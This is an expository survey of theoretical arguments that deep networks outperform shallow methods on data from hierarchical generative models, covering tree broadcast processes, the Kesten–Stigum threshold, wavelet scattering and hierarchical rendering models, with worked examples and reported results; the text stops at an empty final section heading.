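# Why deep networks may outperform shallow methods on data from hierarchical generative models: the theoretical argument

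## Data generated by a hierarchy, and what "shallow" can mean

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Since about 2010, these networks have replaced older methods in speech recognition, image recognition and language processing. Their size alone does not explain their success. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) observe in *Deep Learning for AI* that deep networks often do better on new examples than networks with few layers and the same number of adjustable parameters.

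One proposed explanation is that the images and sentences people want machines to recognise come from a hierarchical generative model, a random process that makes each data point in stages, from one top-level cause (often the label to be predicted) down to the observed features. According to this hypothesis, a deep network can learn such data efficiently by undoing the stages one after another, while a method without depth cannot. In *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, Elchanan Mossel (2018) explicitly proposed the first part, that deep networks can learn such data efficiently. He also pointed out that for each of the earlier candidates for such a process (wavelet scattering networks, hierarchical rendering models and compositional functions), researchers lacked a proof either that efficient learning is possible or that it requires depth.

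A photograph of a dog illustrates the idea. The top level is the label "dog". The next level sets the breed, posture and lighting, the third the position of the head, ears and legs, and the fourth the outline and fur of each part. The last level sets the pixels, which are all the camera records. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the layers of a trained image network as running in the opposite direction. The first layer typically detects edges, the second particular arrangements of edges, the third parts of familiar objects, and later layers whole objects.

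Text can be described in a similar way. A restaurant reviewer might start from an unfavourable verdict, choose two complaints, give each a few sentences, and build the sentences from phrases and the phrases from words. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* that linguists have drawn sentences as trees since the nineteenth century. The hidden nodes of such a tree can stand for topics or grammatical structure. Words at opposite ends of the review tend to agree in tone because they share a cause near the top of the tree.

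### Depth, width and training

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results together with an offset, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, for example max(0, x). Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For an input x, a network with L layers computes

z₁ = σ(W₁x + a₁), z₂ = σ(W₂z₁ + a₂), and so on up to an output W_L z_(L−1) + a_L,

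where the tables of weights W and the offsets a are the parameters. Depth is the number of layers L, and width is the largest number of units in any layer. This is the convention of Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, under which a two-layer network has one layer of nonlinear units followed by a weighted sum. The nonlinear function is essential, because without it any stack of layers collapses into a single weighted sum.

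Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, which is the network's average error on the training examples. Gradient descent computes how steeply the loss rises or falls with each parameter and moves all parameters a small step downhill: θ_t = θ_(t−1) − η∇L(θ_(t−1)), where θ is the list of all parameters, ∇L the list of slopes and η the step size. In practice, engineers estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. Because the procedure uses only the local slope, it can stall far from the best parameters.

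### A symbol copied down a tree

The simplest mathematical model of data generated in stages is the broadcast process on a tree. The root takes one of q symbols at random. Every node has b children, and each child, independently of the others, copies its parent with probability λ and otherwise takes a random symbol, which may be the same as its parent's. After h levels there are n = b^h leaves. An observer sees only the leaves and has to infer the root.

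Mossel (2004), in *Survey: Information Flow on Trees*, traces the process to genetics, communication theory and statistical physics. In genetics, the root represents a letter in an ancestor's DNA, and the leaves represent the letter at the same position in living descendants. Mossel says his tree models do not suit images or language, but they allow exact calculation of what can be inferred from the leaves. Later models, including the random hierarchy model of 2023, replace copying with rules that expand one symbol into a group of symbols.

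An observer could take a census of the leaves, counting how many carry each symbol and ignoring their positions. Another option is belief propagation, which works up from the leaves to compute the exact probability of each root symbol. It visits each node once, so its running time is proportional to n, but it must process the h levels in order.

### Nine leaves, worked in full

Suppose there are two symbols, plus and minus, and a root has three children, each with three leaves. If λ = 0.8, a child equals its parent with probability 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9. Suppose the leaves are (+ + −), (+ + −), (− − −). Minus is then the majority symbol among the leaves, 5 to 4.

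Belief propagation works with odds, here the probability of plus divided by the probability of minus. A plus leaf is nine times as likely under a plus parent as under a minus parent (probability 0.9 against 0.1), so it multiplies the parent's odds by 9, and a minus leaf multiplies them by 1/9. The factors multiply because a node's children take their symbols independently given the node's symbol. A group (+ + −) therefore gives its middle node odds of 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 9, and (− − −) gives 1/729.

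Each middle node is a noisy copy of the root that matches it nine times in ten, so odds of o at a middle node become (0.9o + 0.1)/(0.1o + 0.9) at the root.

| Leaves | Odds at the middle node | Odds after the upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| + + − | 9 | 8.2/1.8 = 4.56 |
| + + − | 9 | 8.2/1.8 = 4.56 |
| − − − | 1/729 | 73.8/656.2 = 0.112 |

The product of the last column is 2.33, so the root is plus with probability 2.33/3.33, or about 70 per cent, even though most of the leaves are minus.

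The reversal comes from the edge between the root and the third middle node. A single flip there would turn all the leaves below it, so the node's contribution can never fall below 1/9, however many of those leaves are minus. The census instead counts the three leaves as three separate votes. Counting flips also favors a plus root. From a plus root, the leaves require at least three flips: one on the edge to the third middle node and one in each of the other two groups. From a minus root they require at least four, but those four flips can happen in four different ways, so the odds in favor of plus are about 2.3 rather than 9.

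If the leaves are rearranged as (+ + +), (+ − −), (− − −), there are still four pluses and five minuses, but the probability of a plus root drops to 18 per cent. An observer who knew only the count, and not the leaves' positions, would have to average over all arrangements and would estimate that probability at about 26 per cent.

How much this matters depends on how often such patterns occur. Over all possible outcomes on this small tree, the census picks the wrong root 4.7 per cent of the time and belief propagation 4.1 per cent. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) reports that belief propagation also gains little over the census on much taller trees with two symbols and two children per node, at every noise level. The example therefore shows that position matters, but not that it matters much, and a strong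 case for depth needs a different setting.

### The Kesten–Stigum threshold

On a tall tree, whether the census is useful depends on whether the signal grows faster than the noise. If plus counts as +1 and minus as −1, and the root is plus, the average score of a single leaf is λ^h, which is only 0.012 for λ = 0.8 and h = 20. The average total over all leaves is (bλ)^h. If the leaves varied independently, the spread of the total around this average would be about the square root of the number of leaves, b^(h/2). The squared ratio of average to spread would then be (bλ²)^h, which grows with the height of the tree if bλ² is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if bλ² is below 1. The point bλ² = 1 is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold, after limit theorems that Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum published in 1966.

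Leaves share ancestors, so they do not vary independently, but this does not change the threshold. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' calculation, extended from two children to b, shows that above the threshold the variance of the total divided by its squared average approaches (1 − λ²)/(bλ² − 1) as levels are added. The worked tree has bλ² = 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, so the ratio approaches 0.36/0.92 = 0.39. The average total therefore stays about 1.6 standard deviations from zero, on the side of the root's symbol, however many levels the tree has. With λ = 0.5, bλ² would be 0.75, and the census of a tall tree would carry almost no information about its root. Mossel and Peres (2003), in *Information flow on trees*, proved that the census fails in this way below the threshold for broadcast processes in general, with the second-largest eigenvalue of the copying probabilities in place of λ.

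Belief propagation leads to the same number, bλ². Let s be the difference between the probabilities that a node is plus and that it is minus. When the evidence is weak, the exact rule reduces to adding up the children's values of s and multiplying by λ, which is a form of counting. A weak signal is then multiplied by bλ² per level on average, so it persists up to the root only above the threshold, where bλ² > 1.

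Mossel's survey gives the theorem that, with two symbols and bλ² at most 1, no method, including belief propagation, beats guessing by a margin that lasts as the tree grows. Processing the tree level by level doesn't guarantee an advantage over the plain census either. A naive rule takes the majority within each group of three, then the majority of those majorities, and so on up the tree. It gives the right answer on the nine leaves above, but on tall trees with three children per node it needs λ above 2/3, whereas the census needs only λ above 0.577.

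Once bλ exceeds 1 by any fixed margin, the root can be recovered if the number of symbols, q, is large enough. For b = 3 and λ between 0.33 and 0.577, the arrangement of the leaves in a tall tree then identifies the root better than a guess, even though the census is useless. Mossel uses this range in his tree model of 2016 to 2018 to separate one class of algorithms from another.

### Three advantages that depth might bring

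Belief propagation needs no training because it is given the tree and λ. A neural network is given neither and has to learn from examples that pair the leaf values with the root value. A claim that depth helps may therefore be about what a network can represent, how much data it needs, or how well it can be trained.

A depth separation is a proof that a deep network of moderate size can compute some function that no shallower network of moderate size can. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) describes the usual form of the result, in which a network with few layers would need exponentially many units. Such theorems concern the best possible parameters and leave open whether any training procedure would find them.

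It may also reduce the number of training examples needed to reach a given error, called the sample complexity. This number can be large even when the target is simple. The census is a sum with equal weights, yet a linear classifier (a method that learns one weight per leaf) has to learn those weights from data. Garnier-Brun and colleagues estimate that on a tall two-symbol tree with two children per node and a flip probability of 0.12, their classifier needs roughly n^0.58 examples to begin to beat guessing.

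Finally, depth may make it easier for training to find a good solution. Noisy parity shows that this is a separate question from whether a network can represent the solution or whether there are enough examples to identify it. In this problem, the label records whether an odd number of inputs in a hidden subset equal 1, and a small fraction of labels are flipped at random. A small network can represent the rule. Because n inputs have only 2^n subsets, a number of examples proportional to n is enough, in principle, to identify the right one. But no known algorithm finds it efficiently, and Gaitonde and colleagues cite such problems as evidence that concepts that are easy to represent can be hard for any method to learn.

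The same gap affects depth separations. In 2016 Matus Telgarsky constructed a rapidly oscillating function that deep networks can compute with few units but much shallower ones cannot. Malach and colleagues proved that gradient descent fails to learn this function even in a deep network that could represent it exactly. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of deep networks to the structure of target functions, but they acknowledge that efficient representation does not guarantee efficient learning. A theorem on representation alone therefore supports only part of the hypothesis. The full hypothesis also requires that a deep network can learn hierarchical data from a feasible number of examples by a feasible procedure, and that shallow methods cannot.

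### Five meanings of "shallow"

The alternative also needs a definition. Researchers who compare deep methods with "shallow" ones have at least five different things in mind:

- A two-layer network: one layer of trained nonlinear units, followed by a weighted sum.
- A fixed-feature method: the designer chooses the features of the input in advance, and training adjusts only the weights on them, as in kernel methods.
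- A constant-depth network or circuit: the number of layers stays the same as the tree grows, while the number of units or logic gates may grow as a power of n.
- A low-degree polynomial: a sum of terms that each combine only a few inputs. The census is the simplest case, with one input per term.
- Mossel's count-based algorithm: from the labelled data it receives only tallies of how often each symbol, or each small combination of symbols, occurs under each label, though it sees all the unlabelled data in full.

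Some results about one meaning of "shallow" also apply to another. For example, a proof that no constant-depth network of moderate size can do a task also rules out two-layer networks of moderate size. Often, however, results do not transfer. Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved in 2019 that fixed-feature methods cannot efficiently learn even a single unit that computes max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the inputs. Gradient descent can learn the same unit with a two-layer network. So the failure of kernels on hierarchical data is not, by itself, evidence that a two-layer network would fail too.

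Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2019), in *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?*, proved that constant-depth circuits of moderate size built from AND, OR and NOT gates cannot beat guessing on the broadcast process on tall two-symbol trees, for any λ strictly between 0 and 1. By contrast, the census, a polynomial of degree one, does beat guessing above the Kesten–Stigum threshold. If the circuit may also contain majority gates, constant depth is enough to match belief propagation's accuracy on tall trees, provided bλ² is sufficiently large.

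The opposite mismatch occurs in trees where the second eigenvalue is zero. In *Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials*, Koehler and Mossel (2021) proved that for these trees, even polynomials whose terms each combine up to n^c leaves, for some constant c above 0, have no correlation with the root. Belief propagation, however, recovers the root in linear time if each node has enough children. Low-degree polynomials usually serve as a stand-in for fast algorithms in general, but here they fail where a fast algorithm succeeds. Koehler and Mossel call their results and the circuit results "incomparable".

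## Wavelet scattering networks, from 2012

Wavelet scattering is the oldest of the three accounts that Mossel found incomplete, and it starts from image recognition rather than a model of how images are generated. Two handwritten 3s can differ in almost every pixel because one sits further left or has a longer tail. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, looked for a description of a signal that ignores shifts, changes only slightly under slight stretching or bending, and keeps fine detail. The description should not ignore all bending because, as Bruna and Mallat (2012) point out in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, enough bending turns a 1 into a 7.

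The classical way to ignore shifts is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves that run across its whole width. The strength of each wave doesn't depend on the image's position. But stretching the image by one per cent moves a wave with 200 cycles to 198, so a description that records the strength at each frequency changes a great deal. The effect is worse at higher frequencies. A wavelet, by contrast, is a short burst of ripples that fades out within a small area. It responds to a whole band of frequencies, so a slight stretch hardly changes its response.

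### Filter, modulus, filter, average

The network first slides a wavelet ψ₁ over the image x and records how well the patch at each position matches it. This is a convolution, written x ⋆ ψ₁. The network repeats it with copies of the wavelet enlarged by successive factors of two and rotated to several orientations (six in Bruna and Mallat's experiments), producing one filtered image per copy.

These filtered images shift when x shifts, so they need averaging. But their values swing evenly around zero and would average to zero for every image, so a nonlinear step has to come first. Bruna and Mallat use complex wavelets, each equivalent to a pair of ripples a quarter of a cycle apart, and the modulus |x ⋆ ψ₁| is the combined strength of the two responses. Up to a constant phase, the modulus is the only operation that commutes with deformations, preserves the signal's energy and never pushes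 two signals further apart. Averaging it with a smooth window φ, about 2^J pixels wide, gives the first-order coefficients |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ.

For a second-order coefficient, the modulus image passes through another wavelet and another modulus before the averaging:

S₂x = ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

The result is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position. Unlike most such networks, it uses fixed filters rather than trained ones, and it gives outputs at every layer.

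Mallat follows the sum of two waves through both layers. For example, a row of pixels might contain a wave of strength 1 with 20 cycles across the row and a wave of strength 0.5 with 22 cycles, both of which ψ₁ passes at full strength. The waves drift in and out of step twice along the row, so the modulus varies between 0.75 and 0.25, with an average of 0.53. A second row containing a single wave of strength 1.06 has a constant modulus of 0.53, so after averaging, the two rows have the same first-order coefficient. A second wavelet, tuned to two cycles per row, responds to the variation in the modulus and gives 0.12 for the pair of waves and zero for the single wave.

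The averaging loses information, since the wavelet moduli before averaging determine the image up to a constant factor, according to a theorem that Bruna and Mallat cite. They also show two textures with the same Fourier spectrum, one a photograph and the other random noise. On a scale where 1 means no detectable difference, the textures score 1 with first-order coefficients and 5 with second-order ones.

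The amount that the second layer recovers depends on the width of the window. Bruna and Mallat measured how the energy (the sum of squares) of photographs in the Caltech-101 collection divides among the orders, in per cent:

| Window width | Plain average | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 76.3 | 21.9 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| 32 pixels | 44.6 | 45.3 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
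| 128 pixels | 0 | 73.4 | 22.0 | 3.6 |

In the scattering account, networks need depth because a description that ignores large shifts requires a wide averaging window, which loses more information, so further layers have to recover what is lost. Since the modulus moves content to lower frequencies, ψ₂ has to be coarser than ψ₁, and each layer captures variation at a larger scale than the one before. In an image, ψ₁ might respond to the threads of a fabric and ψ₂ to the spacing of its folds.

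The depth of a scattering network can mean two things. One is its order, the number of wavelets a signal passes through, and two is usually enough. The other is the number of layers used to compute it. Building the wide wavelets out of small filters, one step for each doubling of scale, turns the same transform into a network about J layers deep, where J is the number of doublings.

### The theorems

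Mallat proved that the distance between the coefficients of two signals never exceeds the distance between the signals. For suitable wavelets, the total energy of the coefficients of all orders equals the signal's energy, and the difference between the coefficients of a signal and those of its shifted copy approaches zero as the window grows without limit.

The main theorem concerns deformations. Let x_τ be the image x after each point u has moved by a small displacement τ(u), and let L be the number of wavelet layers. In Bruna and Mallat's version, for images of limited extent,

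‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · L · ‖x‖ · (2^(−J) max|τ| + max|∇τ|),

apart from a term that is negligible when the displacement varies smoothly. The constant C doesn't depend on the image. The first term in the brackets is the largest displacement relative to the window, so a shift of two pixels counts for little when the window is 128 pixels wide. The second is the largest local stretch. Frequency doesn't appear at all, which is the improvement on the Fourier transform. For a uniform stretch, Mallat also gives a lower bound of the same order, so the estimate can't be much better.

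Mallat's theorems apply to signals of finite energy. *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) extends the deformation result to signals whose q-th power has a finite integral, for 1 < q ≤ 2, and leaves the case q = 1 open.

The energy theorem implies that the energy left for further layers shrinks to zero. In practice it shrinks fast, and the third order in the results above carries less than 4 per cent of the energy even with the widest window. The theory therefore justifies a second layer but also justifies stopping soon afterwards, which makes it awkward to use as an explanation of very deep networks.

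### Digits, textures and photographs

The early results were strong where shifts, deformations and texture make up most of the variation. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, second-order scattering with a support vector machine had an error rate of 0.43 per cent using all 60,000 training images, against 0.53 per cent for a trained convolutional network. With only 300 training images, scattering with a simpler classifier had an error rate of 4.7 per cent, against 7.2 per cent for the trained network. On CUReT, a set of photographs of 61 materials under varying light and angle, the error rate was 0.5 per cent with first-order coefficients and 0.2 per cent with second-order ones.

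Objects are harder for scattering networks to classify. In *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre (2014) used wavelets that act on position and direction together, and compared a two-layer scattering network with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. On Caltech-101, scattering reached 68.8 per cent accuracy, against 66.2 for the first two trained layers. On the larger Caltech-256, it reached 34.6 per cent, against 39.6. With all seven layers, the trained network reached 85.5 per cent on Caltech-101 and 72.6 on Caltech-256. Adding a third wavelet layer did not reduce the errors, and they concluded that the filters of the third and later layers probably have to be learned.

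Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) put that conclusion into practice in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* by feeding scattering coefficients into a ResNet, a deep convolutional network in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. A 10-layer ResNet on top of scattering classified 68.7 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, nearly the same as an ordinary 18-layer ResNet (68.9) with a similar number of parameters. An ordinary 200-layer ResNet reached 78.3 per cent. Scattering with a linear classifier in place of the trained layers reached 17.4 per cent.

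Fixed wavelets can therefore replace the early layers of a trained network, but most of the accuracy on photographs of objects comes from the trained layers above them. Fixed layers help mainly when data are scarce. On 500 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the hybrid scored 54.7 per cent and a comparable fully trained network 46.5. On all 50,000, the hybrid scored 93.1 per cent and the fully trained network 95.7.

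### Partly learned scattering in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not changed that division of labour. *Scattering Networks on Noncommutative Finite Groups* (2025) extends purely fixed networks from ordinary shifts to other families of symmetries. The best version classified 97.08 per cent of 2,400 MNIST test digits correctly, against 92 per cent without scattering. Using more than three layers brought no improvement.

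Other researchers use wavelets as a starting point or framework and learn the rest from data. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, set the initial filters of a trainable network so that it computes exactly the scattering transform, then trained it with a penalty for moving away from those filters. On four collections of textures, materials and satellite images, it outperformed the alternatives, including the same network with random initial filters and the unmodified scattering transform, when training data were extremely scarce. On the least texture-like collection, a design with fixed wavelets and learned mixing between them overtook it as the training data increased.

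*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) comes closest to learning a hierarchy stage by stage. Each of the network's 11 layers applies fixed wavelets and then mixes the results with learned weights. The researchers set these weights one layer at a time, without labels, by finding the combinations along which the layer's activity varies most over 10,000 photographs. To test the final layer's features, they asked people to match groups of images that excite a feature strongly or weakly. People chose correctly 87 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for the untrained network and 96 per cent for a conventional network trained with labels on all of ImageNet. The figure fell to 60 per cent when only the last layer had learned weights, so learning at the earlier layers clearly matters in this design. However, the test measures whether people can recognise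 the features, not how many examples a classifier would need.

### From coefficients back to images

A scattering transform maps an image to coefficients, whereas a generative model must map coefficients to an image. Whether this is possible depends first on the number of coefficients. With eight directions and a window of 2^J pixels, second-order scattering produces (1 + 8J + 32J(J − 1))/4^J coefficients per pixel. This is 1.63 for J = 4 and 0.67 for J = 5, so Angles and Mallat (2018), in *Generative networks as inverse problems with Scattering transforms*, expected to recover images with windows of up to 16 pixels but not with wider ones. Oyallon and colleagues found the same limit experimentally by adjusting a noise image until its coefficients matched those of a photograph. The resulting copies were good up to J = 4, lost corners and borders at J = 5 and 6, and kept little more than some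 textures from J = 7.

Angles and Mallat compressed the coefficients of each 128 × 128 image into 512 numbers and trained a convolutional network to turn these numbers back into the image. They then fed the network random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. They chose a Gaussian because each coefficient is an average over many pixels, and averages of many nearly independent quantities are approximately Gaussian. After training on photographs of faces, the network produced recognisable new faces with blurred backgrounds. Images of bedrooms lacked most of their fine detail. Moving gradually from one set of 512 numbers to another deformed one image smoothly into the other, which Angles and Mallat attribute to the stability theorem.

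The Gaussian assumption is doubtful, because pixels less than 16 apart in a face are far from independent. Ziomek and Farrahi (2022), in *Modelling Nonlinear Dependencies in the Latent Space of Inverse Scattering*, tested each of the 512 numbers separately. Depending on the test and the dataset, between 35 and 51 of them failed at the 5 per cent level, modestly more than the 26 or so expected by chance. More persuasively, small generative networks trained to produce the 512 numbers jointly gave visibly better digits and faces than independent Gaussian numbers did.

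Even with a good inverse, this is a hierarchical generative model only in a weak sense. The inverting network works from coarse to fine, starting with a 4 × 4 grid and enlarging it layer by layer, but all the randomness enters at the top and every later step is fixed. In the broadcast process, there is a separate random draw for each child, and an observer of the leaves has to undo those draws. The 512 numbers also don't represent a label or attributes such as the dog's breed and posture.

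The data models that do justify scattering have only two stages. For digits, Bruna and Mallat assume that each image is generated by choosing a template and then deforming it. For textures, Zhang and colleagues assume that each image is generated by choosing a random process whose statistics are the same everywhere in the image, then drawing one sample from it. Scattering coefficients estimate those statistics. Neither model contains the long chain of intermediate causes that is supposed to make depth necessary.

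### Learning and the shallow alternatives

The scattering theorems don't establish whether a deep method can learn hierarchical data efficiently, because the filters are given in advance. The closest result to a learning guarantee is from Zhang and colleagues. They proved that, if small changes in the parameters change the output only a little, the gap between a network's training error and its error on new images is bounded by a quantity that grows with the parameters' distance from their scattering initialization and shrinks with the square root of the number of training images. This explains why a network that stays near a good initialization needs less training data. It doesn't show that gradient descent will reach a low training error, and it assumes nothing about a hierarchy in the data.

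No theorem shows that a shallow method must fail. The pairs of images with equal first-order coefficients prove only that one layer of wavelets followed by averaging cannot detect some differences. In the example of the two waves, an ordinary Fourier transform would detect the second wave, although it would be unreliable if the signal were stretched. A Fourier spectrum is not enough to distinguish textures that share it, but second-order scattering depends on statistics of at most four pixels at a time, which a low-degree polynomial can also use.

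Scattering followed by a linear classifier is a fixed-feature method, one of the five meanings of "shallow", even though its features take several layers to compute. Its 17.4 per cent on ImageNet is therefore a failure of one shallow method, and the hybrid's success is evidence for learned layers. Neither result can show that a hierarchy in the data is the reason, because nobody knows the process that generated the photographs.

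## Hierarchical rendering models, from 2015

The data models behind scattering have only two stages. In *A Probabilistic Theory of Deep Learning*, Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2015) defined a process that generates an image in any number of stages, with random choices at each one, and derived the best way to infer those choices from the image. Under strong assumptions, this inference procedure is a convolutional network.

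The process separates an object's class c, which a classifier has to find, from its nuisance variables g, such as pose, position and lighting. Together, c and g determine a template μ(c, g), a noise-free image of the object under those conditions. The observed image is the template plus noise. In principle, a graphics engine like those used for animated films could render the template, but the derivation uses a finite list of templates with known probabilities.

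### From templates to a convolutional layer

Patel and colleagues apply the model to each patch of an image separately. A switch s decides whether the template appears in the patch (s = 1) or the patch stays blank (s = 0):

x = s · μ(c, g) + noise

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance v at every pixel, and all classes and nuisance settings are equally likely. Given the patch x, the logarithm of the probability of a combination (c, g, s) is then

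s · (⟨μ(c, g), x⟩/v − ‖μ(c, g)‖²/(2v) + r)

plus terms that are the same for every combination. Here ⟨μ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching pixels, ‖μ‖² is the sum of the template's squared pixels, and r is the logarithm of the odds that the switch is on. The bracket is a weighted sum of the pixels plus an offset, as in a unit of a neural network.

The classifier searches for the most probable combination. The best s is 1 if the bracket is positive and 0 if it is negative, so maximising over s replaces the bracket with max(0, bracket), the nonlinear function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). If g is the object's position, the templates for different g are shifted copies of one picture, and comparing them all with the image is a convolution. Maximising over g keeps only the best-matching position, which is called max-pooling.

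A row of four pixels, (−1, 1.5, 1.6, 0.5), illustrates the calculation. The pair of values drawn is (2, 1) for class A and (1, 2) for class B, and it can appear at any of three positions. With v = 1 and a switch that is on half the time, r is zero and the offset is −(4 + 1)/2 = −2.5.

| Class | Bracket at position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | After ReLU and max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
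| B | −0.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

The layer chooses B because B at position 2 is the best single explanation of the row. But A is the more probable class, because it also fits fairly well at position 3. Adding up the probabilities of all positions and switch settings, as belief propagation does, gives A 51 per cent. With a noise variance of 0.25, the same sum would give B 59 per cent. Taking the maximum is therefore safe only when the noise is weak enough for one explanation to dominate, and Patel and colleagues justify it on that ground.

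### Stacking the levels

Real objects vary in so many ways at once that no list could hold a template for every combination. The deep version of the model builds each template in h steps, from coarse to fine. For a face, the top level might fix the person and the overall pose, the next level whether the left eye is open, and a lower one the length of the eyelashes. Each step is an affine transformation (a table of weights Λ, plus an offset) chosen by that level's nuisance variables:

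μ(c, g) = Λ₁(g₁) Λ₂(g₂) … Λ_h(g_h) μ(c)

Here μ(c) is an abstract template for the class, and the offsets are set to zero. In practice, each value in the coarse picture has its own switch and its own choice among four positions, and it produces a small patch in the next, finer picture. Only the pixels receive noise.

To classify an image x, the network has to maximise ⟨μ(c, g), x⟩ over all the nuisance variables. Let z be the partly drawn template just above the pixels, and let u_i be the match between the image and the patch that the i-th value of z would paint. The quantity to maximise is then the sum of z_i · u_i, where each u_i depends only on its own position and switch. If every z_i is zero or positive, the best choice is always the one that makes u_i largest, whatever z turns out to be. The network can therefore make this choice before it knows anything about the higher levels:

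x₁ = MaxPool(ReLU(Conv(x)))

Applying the same step to x₁ gives x₂, and so on up to x_h, which the network compares with each μ(c). The number of possible explanations multiplies from level to level, but the network processes each level only once.

If some z_i were negative, the best choice would be the one that makes u_i smallest, and the lower layer would need to know the sign from the layer above. The 2015 derivation mentions this only in a footnote about moving a maximum past a positive number. *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2016) makes it a condition of the model that no z_i is negative, and proves that without this condition the best inference is a "signed" network, which has to allow for both signs.

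### The assumptions behind the match

The correspondence between the model and a standard network depends on all of the following:

- The noise is Gaussian and equally strong at every pixel, which is why each unit starts with a plain weighted sum.
- The noise is weak. For vision in fog or at night, Patel and colleagues suggest a softer rule that keeps several explanations alive.
- Every template is equally likely at every position. If cars appear mostly on the ground and planes mostly in the air, each position needs its own filters and the layer is no longer a convolution.
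- The switches are independent. When two neighbouring patches overlap, a realistic renderer would turn one of them off, but that makes the inference much harder.
- No partly drawn template contains negative values.
- All complete templates have the same sum of squares. This cannot be exactly true, since turning every switch off produces a blank template whose sum of squares is zero. A deep network of this kind therefore maximises the overlap with the image, which is not quite the same as the probability.

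The model still differs from an ordinary network in one way, because a unit's weights and offset both come from the same template, whereas in an ordinary network they are free. Patel and colleagues remove this constraint, a step they call discriminative relaxation. They argue that free weights can compensate when the data do not fit the model, but that they require more labelled examples. They also note that several generative models can relax to the same network. A convolutional network's success on photographs is therefore weak evidence that photographs come from this model.

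Some hierarchical models lead to methods other than convolutional networks. In one variant, each level adds a random "mutation" to its parent's template, as in the evolution of species. The most probable explanation of an image then comes from a decision tree, which starts at the root and at each branch compares the original image with the templates of the children.

### Training by expectation–maximisation

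Expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit a model with hidden variables, alternates between guessing those variables and refitting the parameters to the guesses. In each round, a pass up the network first finds the most probable class, positions and switches for each training image, and a pass down redraws the image from them. A regression at each level then refits the templates so that the coarse picture best predicts the finer one below it. The levels can be refitted separately, without computing gradients.

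In their experiments, Patel and colleagues replaced the regression with a gradient step, partly because it was easier to implement. They therefore tested a convolutional network trained by gradient descent with the additional goal of reconstructing its input. Because that goal needs no labels, the network can also learn from unlabelled images.

### Digits, house numbers and small photographs

With all 60,000 labels of the MNIST digits, the rendering approach and ordinary training gave similar results. A one-layer rendering model had a test error of 1.21 per cent, against 1.30 for an ordinary convolutional network of the same configuration. The rendering model reached 1.5 per cent error after 18 passes through the data, and the ordinary network after 40. With five layers, the ordinary network was slightly better, at 0.81 per cent against 0.89.

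The gains came when most labels were missing. The table gives test errors in per cent for models trained on all 60,000 images but only some of the labels. The convolutional network in the first row is a published baseline.

| Model | 100 labels | 600 labels | 1,000 labels | 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 22.98 | 7.86 | 6.45 | 3.35 |
| Rendering model, 1 layer | 14.47 | 5.61 | 4.67 | 2.96 |
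| Rendering model, 2 layers | 11.81 | 3.73 | 2.88 | 1.72 |
| Rendering model, 5 layers | 3.50 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 0.91 |

More layers helped at every number of labels, but the deeper models also differed in design. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Deep Rendering Mixture Model*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2016) tested which parts of the method mattered. With 100 labels, their five-layer model had an error of 13.41 per cent. Penalizing negative values in the partly drawn templates, which the theory requires to be non-negative, reduced the error only to 12.28. Penalizing class probabilities that stray far from the overall class frequencies reduced it to 1.36, and using both penalties reduced it to 0.57, the best published result at the time. The second penalty acts only on the network's final output and could be added to any classifier, so most of the improvement is only weak evidence about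 hierarchical rendering.

On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the nine-layer model had an error of 6.78 per cent with 1,000 labels, against 8.11 for the best competitor. With 2,000 labels, the competitor did better, with 6.16 per cent against 6.50. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the model's error was 21.50 per cent with 4,000 labels, against 18.63 for the best competitor. With all 50,000 labels, Patel and colleagues reported 11.37 per cent, against 9.27 for the ordinary network on which they had based the design. These results match the prediction from their argument that an incorrect generative model helps when labels are scarce but falls behind when they are plentiful.

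### Successors in 2018 and 2019

*A Bayesian Perspective of Convolutional Neural Networks through a Deconvolutional Generative Model* (2018) presents a successor model. *Neural Rendering Model*, a version of the same work, reverses the direction of the derivation. It starts from a given convolutional network and designs the probabilities of the hidden variables so that inference reproduces the network's calculations. This guarantees the match, but it gives no independent reason to think that photographs arise as the model describes.

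*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) used the successor to recognise inputs unlike the training data. According to the paper's appendix, the model has so many hidden variables that generating natural images from it in a reasonable time is hard. This makes it hard to check the hypothesis by seeing whether the model's images look like photographs.

### Learning the weights and needing the depth

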